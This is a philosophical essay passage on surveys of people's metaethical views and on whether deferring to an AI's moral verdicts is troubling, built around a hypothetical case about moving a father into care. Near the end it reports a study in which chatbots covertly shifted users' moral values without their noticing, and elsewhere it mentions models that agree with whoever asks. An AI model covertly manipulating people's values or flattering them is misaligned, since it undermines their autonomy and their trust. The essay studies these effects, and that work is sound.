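Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, designed an unusually careful survey of people's views about the nature of morality. They explained how such views differ from moral judgments, tested whether participants understood the difference, and excluded about a third for inattention or confusion. That left 117 people, some from Mechanical Turk and some from a college in South Carolina. Participants chose between theories, metaphors and comparisons, such as whether morality is more like science, social convention, personal taste or superstition. They also interpreted disagreements about particular issues, such as abortion and the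 death penalty.

Anti-realist answers made up 77% of responses to the general questions and 89% of responses about particular issues. Half the participants gave anti-realist answers almost every time, and nobody was as consistently realist. But few of these answers ruled out moral truth. Only about a fifth fitted non-cognitivism, and fewer fitted an error theory. The most popular views were that moral truth depends on what one's culture believes and that it depends on what the individual believes.

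The individualist view might make deference pointless, although cultural relativism doesn't. In Pölzler and Wright's version, an action is wrong only if *you* believe it is. The truth of anything Eleanor's friend says about the wrongness of eating meat would then depend on what Eleanor ends up thinking. But thinking the matter through wouldn't help her find the answer either, so this view doesn't explain why people preferred the Eleanor who thought it through.

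The survey offered more anti-realist options than realist ones and included no examples as extreme as murder. The results also depended heavily on how the answers were classified. If two people from the same culture disagree, a realist and a cultural relativist would both say that only one of them is right. Pölzler and Wright therefore also asked about disagreements between people from different cultures. When they reanalysed the data without this question, which many earlier researchers had in effect left out, the share of answers about particular issues classified as realist rose from 11% to 40%. This may also help to reconcile their findings with Andow's, because his story about John and Fred couldn't separate realists from cultural relativists.

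If most people are anti-realists, that weakens Brink's presumption in favour of realism independently of the unease about deference. Brink could reply that he was describing what moral practice presupposes, not predicting what people would say in a survey. Pölzler and Wright answer that realists have offered little evidence that people's unreflective intuitions are any more realist.

The participants were all in the United States or recruited through Mechanical Turk, and Brick's were also American residents. None of these studies compares societies, so they can't test McGrath's suspicion that the unease is largely a modern Western reaction. Testing it would require presenting Eleanor's story, and questions about moral truth, to people who routinely consult elders or religious authorities.

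### Whether moral sentences seem to state anything

In Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*, the same survey becomes evidence against non-cognitivism itself. The argument has three steps:

1. What moral sentences mean depends on how competent speakers are disposed to use and understand them.
2. So if non-cognitivism is true, such speakers should tend to think, after some reflection, that moral sentences don't aim to represent how things are.
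3. They tend to think the opposite.

The evidence for step 3 comes from asking participants whether moral sentences are "truth-apt" (intended to say how things are, and so true or false) or express only feelings, intentions, emotions or attitudes. For moral sentences in general, 73% chose "truth-apt". Most also chose it for each of ten particular sentences, from 62% for a version of the golden rule to 86% for the claim that an equal distribution of wealth is more just than an unequal one. The proportion didn't fall when Pölzler and Wright kept only the 62 people who had shown the best grasp of the distinction.

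A quasi-realist will reply that she would also have chosen "truth-apt", because she calls moral claims true and may say that they express beliefs. Pölzler and Wright looked at the reasons participants gave for their answers. Of the 86 people who chose "truth-apt" for moral sentences in general, only one seemed to have a minimal notion of truth in mind, whereas 54 wrote that moral sentences state facts, express beliefs or something similar. But many quasi-realists also say those things. Pölzler and Wright object that if every such phrase can have a minimal reading, no survey could count against quasi-realism. That is a fair complaint about surveys, but it doesn't show that the participants had a more substantial notion of truth.

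An expressivist can also reject step 1. People can use a language well and still misjudge what its sentences do, so asking them for a theory may not reveal how they use "wrong". The argument is most effective against Ayer's view, on which ordinary speakers who think they are stating moral facts are mistaken about their own remarks. The argument also makes it less likely that the unease comes from a widespread sense that moral sentences state nothing.

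### Calling something wrong without disapproving of it

Fletcher's explanation works only if people connect moral judgment with feeling, whatever they think about truth. *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies* (Soria-Ruiz and Franzén 2023) provides evidence about this from what people find odd to say. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Sincerely saying that it is raining expresses the belief that it is. If calling murder wrong expresses disapproval in the same way, then "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound absurd too. Jack Woods had argued that it doesn't, and that this is a serious problem for expressivism.

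Soria-Ruiz and Franzén asked people online whether such sentences make sense. They compared sentences about the speaker with sentences about someone else, such as "Murder is wrong, but Bill doesn't disapprove of it", which should sound fine. To keep people's moral opinions from determining their answers, they used sentences about murder, volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified act ("what she did").

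People were less willing to accept a sentence calling something wrong when it ended with "but I don't disapprove of it" than when it ended with "but Bill doesn't disapprove of it". The difference was larger between "but I don't think that it is wrong" and "but Ann doesn't think that it is wrong". So calling something wrong without disapproving of it seems odd, but less odd than calling it wrong without thinking that it is. In the main version of the study, people accepted the sentence ending with "but I don't disapprove of it" about half the time.

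The method exaggerates the second difference somewhat. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén left out anyone who didn't react to the "think" sentences as expected, which removed 32 of 80 participants in that version. This guaranteed that the remaining participants would show a large difference for "think", but not for "disapprove". In a later version, however, they left out only 6 of 60, and the difference between the two kinds of sentence remained.

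That later version added "that's my opinion" after the claim that murder is wrong. People then found "but I don't disapprove of it" much odder. Without the addition, some people had probably taken "wrong" to mean wrong by other people's standards, as when a visitor says that eating pork is wrong around here.

This second way of using "wrong" may also affect how people hear the tourist. When he says "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me", the mention of Ruth may lead listeners to think he means wrong by *her* standards. His remark would then sound odd because he seems to assert a moral view as his own and then attribute it to someone else. One could test this by asking people how acceptable they find "Watching boxing is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it", with and without "Ruth told me" in the middle. If mentioning Ruth made the sentence more acceptable, that would suggest listeners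 were treating the view as hers.

The results fit sentiment expressivism better than they fit a realism on which moral judgment has nothing to do with feeling. But realists who think that moral beliefs normally come with disapproval would also expect the sentence to sound somewhat odd, and they can more easily explain why it sounds less odd than Moore's. Plan expressivism gets less support. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén didn't test "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it", but they find it clearly acceptable, as we would expect if people can judge an action wrong and intend to do it anyway.

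## Following an AI's moral verdicts

People take moral questions to AI systems as well as to friends. Suppose Nora's father is 84, has fallen twice this winter and refuses to leave his house. Nora has found him a place in a care home and could get him there against his wishes. She describes the situation to an AI and asks for a one-word answer to whether it would be wrong to move him. The AI replies "Yes". She accepts the answer and cancels the place.

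Nora is a nurse who has read a lot about falls, so she doesn't think the AI knows more about the risks than she does, and her judgment isn't impaired. Most real users would suspect that the AI knew more than they did about how people fare when they move into care unwillingly, and could take the "yes" as a sign that such moves go badly. Their reliance would be impure or indirect, and would probably bother people less.

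### What Nora has acquired

If moral judgments are feelings, Nora has accepted the verdict only if she now feels something like guilt at the thought of moving her father. She knows him and can picture him in the home, so she has something specific to react to. She may well have already felt both guilty about moving him and afraid of leaving him alone, and the AI's answer may only have made the guilt outweigh the fear. There would then be little to be uneasy about. But if she had felt only relief at finding a place, a "yes" on a screen would be unlikely, on Fletcher's account, to make her feel guilty. A sentiment expressivist would then have to say that Nora cancelled the place without yet thinking that the move would be wrong.

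Plan expressivists would say that Nora has acquired a plan not to move her father, and that she can have this plan whatever she feels. Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* describes Gibbard as holding that a plan can make sense because it rests on trusted advice and still be incorrect. So Nora may have been sensible to adopt the plan even if the AI's answer is mistaken, provided she had good reason to trust the AI. Her difficulty is that she doesn't know what the plan covers. If her father falls again, or begins to forget where he is, she can't work out from a bare "yes" whether to stick to it. But the walker who turns left on her guide's word has the same difficulty if the path turns out to be flooded, so this doesn't explain why moral deference seems worse than other kinds.

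A quasi-realist can add that Nora's judgment is true if the move would be wrong, and that she may even know this if the AI is reliable about such questions. There are reasons to doubt that it is. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on language models' advice, cites research in which models tended to affirm both sides of moral conflicts, and other research in which models often disagreed with one another about everyday dilemmas. If Nora's brother had asked the same AI whether it would be wrong to leave their father at risk, he might have got a "yes" too.

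A realist who values understanding would find something missing even if the AI were perfectly reliable. Nora may know that the move would be wrong without knowing whether that is because her father understands the risks, because he would be miserable, or because she once promised never to do it. She therefore can't let him stay at home for the reasons that make it right. McGrath sees this loss in pure deference, including deference to artificial advisers. Nora also can't explain to her brother why she cancelled the move.

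### When the AI gives reasons

Now suppose the answer comes with an explanation. Nora's father understands that he may fall again and has decided to accept the risk. An alarm and a daily visit would make a fall less dangerous, and moving him would take away his say in how he lives. Nora knew all this but hadn't connected these facts. If she now sees for herself why the move would be wrong, she is no longer deferring, because the AI has only drawn her attention to what she already knew. Her guilt is now about something definite, she will reconsider her plan if he stops understanding the danger, and she can act for the right reasons. On all the theories, this is an improvement, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

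She might instead take the AI's explanation on trust, believing that her father's right to take risks settles the matter without seeing why it should outweigh the danger. She would then have another belief but not much more understanding, and perhaps no more feeling than before.

A fluent explanation can also make a verdict look better supported than it is. Krügel and colleagues based their runaway trolley experiment on answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, when researchers asked it the same question in slightly different words and got arguments both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on that dilemma by the time of their paper, but the problem is more general, because a single value can often support either side of a hard question. In Nora's case, concern for her father's welfare could also justify moving him. She would do well to ask for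 the best case for the opposite answer before relying on the explanation.

### Whether the AI needs an attitude of its own

Deferring means relying on someone else's judgment, and expressivists take a moral judgment to be an attitude. If an AI has no moral attitudes, it may seem to have no judgment for Nora to adopt.

Some views of advice support this conclusion. Kim, in *How to Guide with Words*, argues that moral advice is a speech act meant to guide hearers for their own sake and for morality's sake, and that the speaker's intentions determine what kind of speech act it is. On this view, a system without intentions can't advise Nora at all, however useful its output is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that large language models have a moral position to express, since they can produce responses from several incompatible normative perspectives.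 It also points out that people, unlike models, have to live with their moral decisions. An AI has no father and can't plan to leave him at home. If Bertie's steak dinners make his testimony about meat suspect, the AI's verdict might be suspect for a similar reason.

On the opposing view, the AI's sentence needs a meaning, but nobody has to hold the attitude it expresses on this occasion. An actor who says "Stealing is wrong" on stage uses the words in their ordinary sense, whatever she thinks of stealing. Expressivists can explain that sense by the attitude people normally use the words to express. Nora can then understand the AI's answer and adopt the attitude herself. Whether she should depends on how reliable the answers are. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a similar view of expertise in general. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to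 communicate its reasons. Lange finds it compelling that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and treats this as a reason to drop that requirement.

The view that no attitude is needed is more convincing. We rely on thermometers without supposing that they believe anything, and Howell's unease about his moral app didn't depend on whether the app disapproved of anything. A quasi-realist can allow that a system might predict which attitudes would survive improvement without having any itself. But its reliability would need a source. If an AI has learned from many people's considered judgments, Nora could treat its answer as evidence of what those people would say, and would in effect be deferring to them. *Recognition Without Authorization* casts doubt on this, because it describes models' moral stances as internally consistent but detached from the norms of any particular community.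 Nora would find it hard to say whose judgment she was relying on.

### Advisers that ask questions

Some philosophers would rather the AI didn't answer Nora's question. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish deference from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points out of the window, she sees the rain for herself. They think that artificial moral advisers, AI systems built to help people become morally better, should do the equivalent of pointing.

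An exhaustive AI adviser makes the moral decisions and leaves people to carry them out. An auxiliary adviser works from values the user has entered, so it might tell Nora to leave her father at home because she ranked freedom above safety. A Socratic adviser, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed, would ask Nora what she means by "safe", whether two of her claims conflict, and why she thinks her best reason is better than the others.

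Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic design because they think making people morally better requires improving their motives. Someone who only follows verdicts would be no better off than before if she lost access to the machine, much as people who always follow a navigation app don't learn their way around. She might even be worse off, because moral skills weaken without practice. Sentiment expressivists have another reason to like the design, since a good question can draw attention to what feelings respond to.

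However, this argument is about how to improve people, and Nora may have a more urgent aim. If the care home needs an answer tomorrow, it matters more to her father that she gets the decision right than that she learns from it. Questions don't help everyone either. Peter's housemates tried to show him what was sexist about certain men, and he often couldn't see it. The AI's design also can't determine how people use it. Landes and colleagues note that a pointed question can work as an assertion, as "Are you sure you want to put him in a home?" might. A user can also treat an outright verdict as something to think about.

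People who consult an AI may already want something other than a verdict. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

| What the adviser recommended | Reasons it gave | How often people chose to ask it |
|---|---|---|
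| The option the person's values favoured | From the person's own values | 31% |
| The option the person's values favoured | From a competing value | 29% |
| The opposite option | From the person's own values | 40% |

Perhaps participants wanted to hear a challenge in terms they could accept, which is close to what Landes and colleagues recommend. But Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option people's values favoured, and a person's actual opinion could differ from that. Some participants may have chosen the adviser with the opposite recommendation because they agreed with it.

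Later in the study, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They rejected all of them in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message, and 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf. Someone like Nora might ask an AI whether to move her father but not let it make the arrangements.

### Weighing the answer with other evidence

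Nora could also give the AI's "yes" some weight without letting it settle the question. Lange defends this approach against "AI preemptionism", the view that the output of a reliable AI should replace one's own reasons. Preemptionists argue that if the AI is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will lead you to make more mistakes. Lange objects that a good record can make a fallible system look infallible. People who give up their own reasons for an unexplained output also have nothing left to check it against.

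On the total-evidence view that Lange prefers, the output is one reason to consider along with the others. It should still carry a lot of weight when the AI has an established advantage, and people should then defer by default. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
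- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- They have reasons of their own that the AI plausibly didn't take into account.

Lange's conditions are meant for fields such as medical imaging, and moral questions fit them badly. Doctors can compare an AI's reading of a scan with a later biopsy, but there is no agreed set of answers for testing verdicts about care homes. Other models might give Nora a different verdict. She also knows things she didn't type in, such as how her father used to talk about his mother's years in a home. By Lange's standards, she shouldn't simply defer.

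She can still learn something from the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts out 40% confident that the move would be wrong. She thinks that the AI answers "yes" in 80% of cases in which such a move is wrong and in 20% of cases in which it isn't. Her confidence should rise to:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

But perhaps she worded her question in a way that invited agreement, so that she would have got a "yes" in 60% of the cases in which the move is fine. Then her confidence should rise only to:

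(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.47

An adviser that tends to agree with whoever is asking provides little evidence, even if it usually recognises wrong actions as wrong.

Weighing the answer in this way still involves some deference. In the first calculation, Nora comes to think that the move is probably wrong, and only the AI's answer has changed her mind. She has kept her own reasons, but she can't say why the balance has shifted. She also has to avoid counting the same facts twice. She described her father's falls and wishes in her question, so they presumably influenced the AI's answer, and she shouldn't treat it as independent of them.

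### Influence without deference

Experiments suggest that AI advice changes people's moral judgments. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people heard a group give wrong answers before giving their own. They randomly divided 165 people into four groups and gave everyone 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without outside influence. Another group joined a video call with six people working for the researchers, four of whom answered before the participant did. The other two groups first heard an AI, which was actually a recording in a synthetic voice. In one group it gave only its choice, and in the other it added a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers' helpers and the AIs gave answers that went against what most people consider right.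 Participants replied aloud and then recorded their answers privately on a form.

| Source of the answers | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
|---|---|---|
| AI, choice only | 1.56 | 0.8% |
| AI, choice with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| People on a video call | 1.12 | 56.15% |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that didn't, by 0.80 standard deviations. Its influence didn't differ significantly from that of the human majority. The index is hard to interpret, though. It measures how far participants' answers were from "predicted" answers. Venerina and colleagues say they derived the predicted answers from the control group, yet they chose the scripted answers to contradict that group. The study was also fairly small, with about 40 people in each group.

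Even taken at face value, the numbers don't show that people deferred to the AI. Many participants agreed with the human majority aloud but wrote down something else, so they hadn't accepted its verdict. The people who heard the AI's reasons nearly always wrote what they had said, and Venerina and colleagues conclude that they had changed their minds. But someone who is convinced by reasons doesn't have to rely on anyone's word. One participant in this group said the AI had made things clearer but felt the decision was entirely their own. The AI that gave no reasons offered only its word and had the least influence. In interviews, people called it soulless or said it needed more training.

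In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, advice without an argument influenced participants as much as advice with one, even when they knew that it came from ChatGPT. Without an argument, 77% of those whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger off the bridge said that pushing was right, compared with 23% of those whom it advised not to. With an argument, the figures were 70% and 27%. Repetition may explain why Venerina and colleagues got a different result. Their participants heard an AI give one objectionable answer after another, whereas those in the trolley experiment read advice about only one dilemma. Hearing so many objectionable answers gave participants good reason to conclude that the AI was a poor judge, unless its reasons made the answers seem sensible.

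The people who followed ChatGPT's bare advice may not have deferred in the full sense either. Someone who defers takes the adviser's verdict as a reason to think the claim is true, but these people rated ChatGPT's moral authority at only 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 6. Advice can also change a person's answer by giving her an excuse to stop agonising or by making one option come to mind more easily.

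People can even be influenced without noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient, and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive conversations shifted judgments in the intended direction by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the shifts grew to about 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. The control conversations had no effect. Participants didn't realise that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found both equally convincing. If they thought they had reached their new views by themselves, they had no deference to feel uneasy about. Socratic advisers may pose the same risk, because a conversation can steer people without giving them a verdict to question.

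The shifts didn't extend to views about punishment. If judging an action wrong consists in resenting it, and resentment makes people want to punish, a sentiment expressivist might have expected those views to change too. Perhaps the conversations changed people's verdicts more than their feelings. But people can come to think an action worse without wanting a harsher penalty for it, so a better test would ask about guilt and resentment directly. Researchers could answer Nora's question for people with either a bare "yes" or a "yes" with reasons, and ask two weeks later whether they still think the move would be wrong and how guilty they would feel about it.
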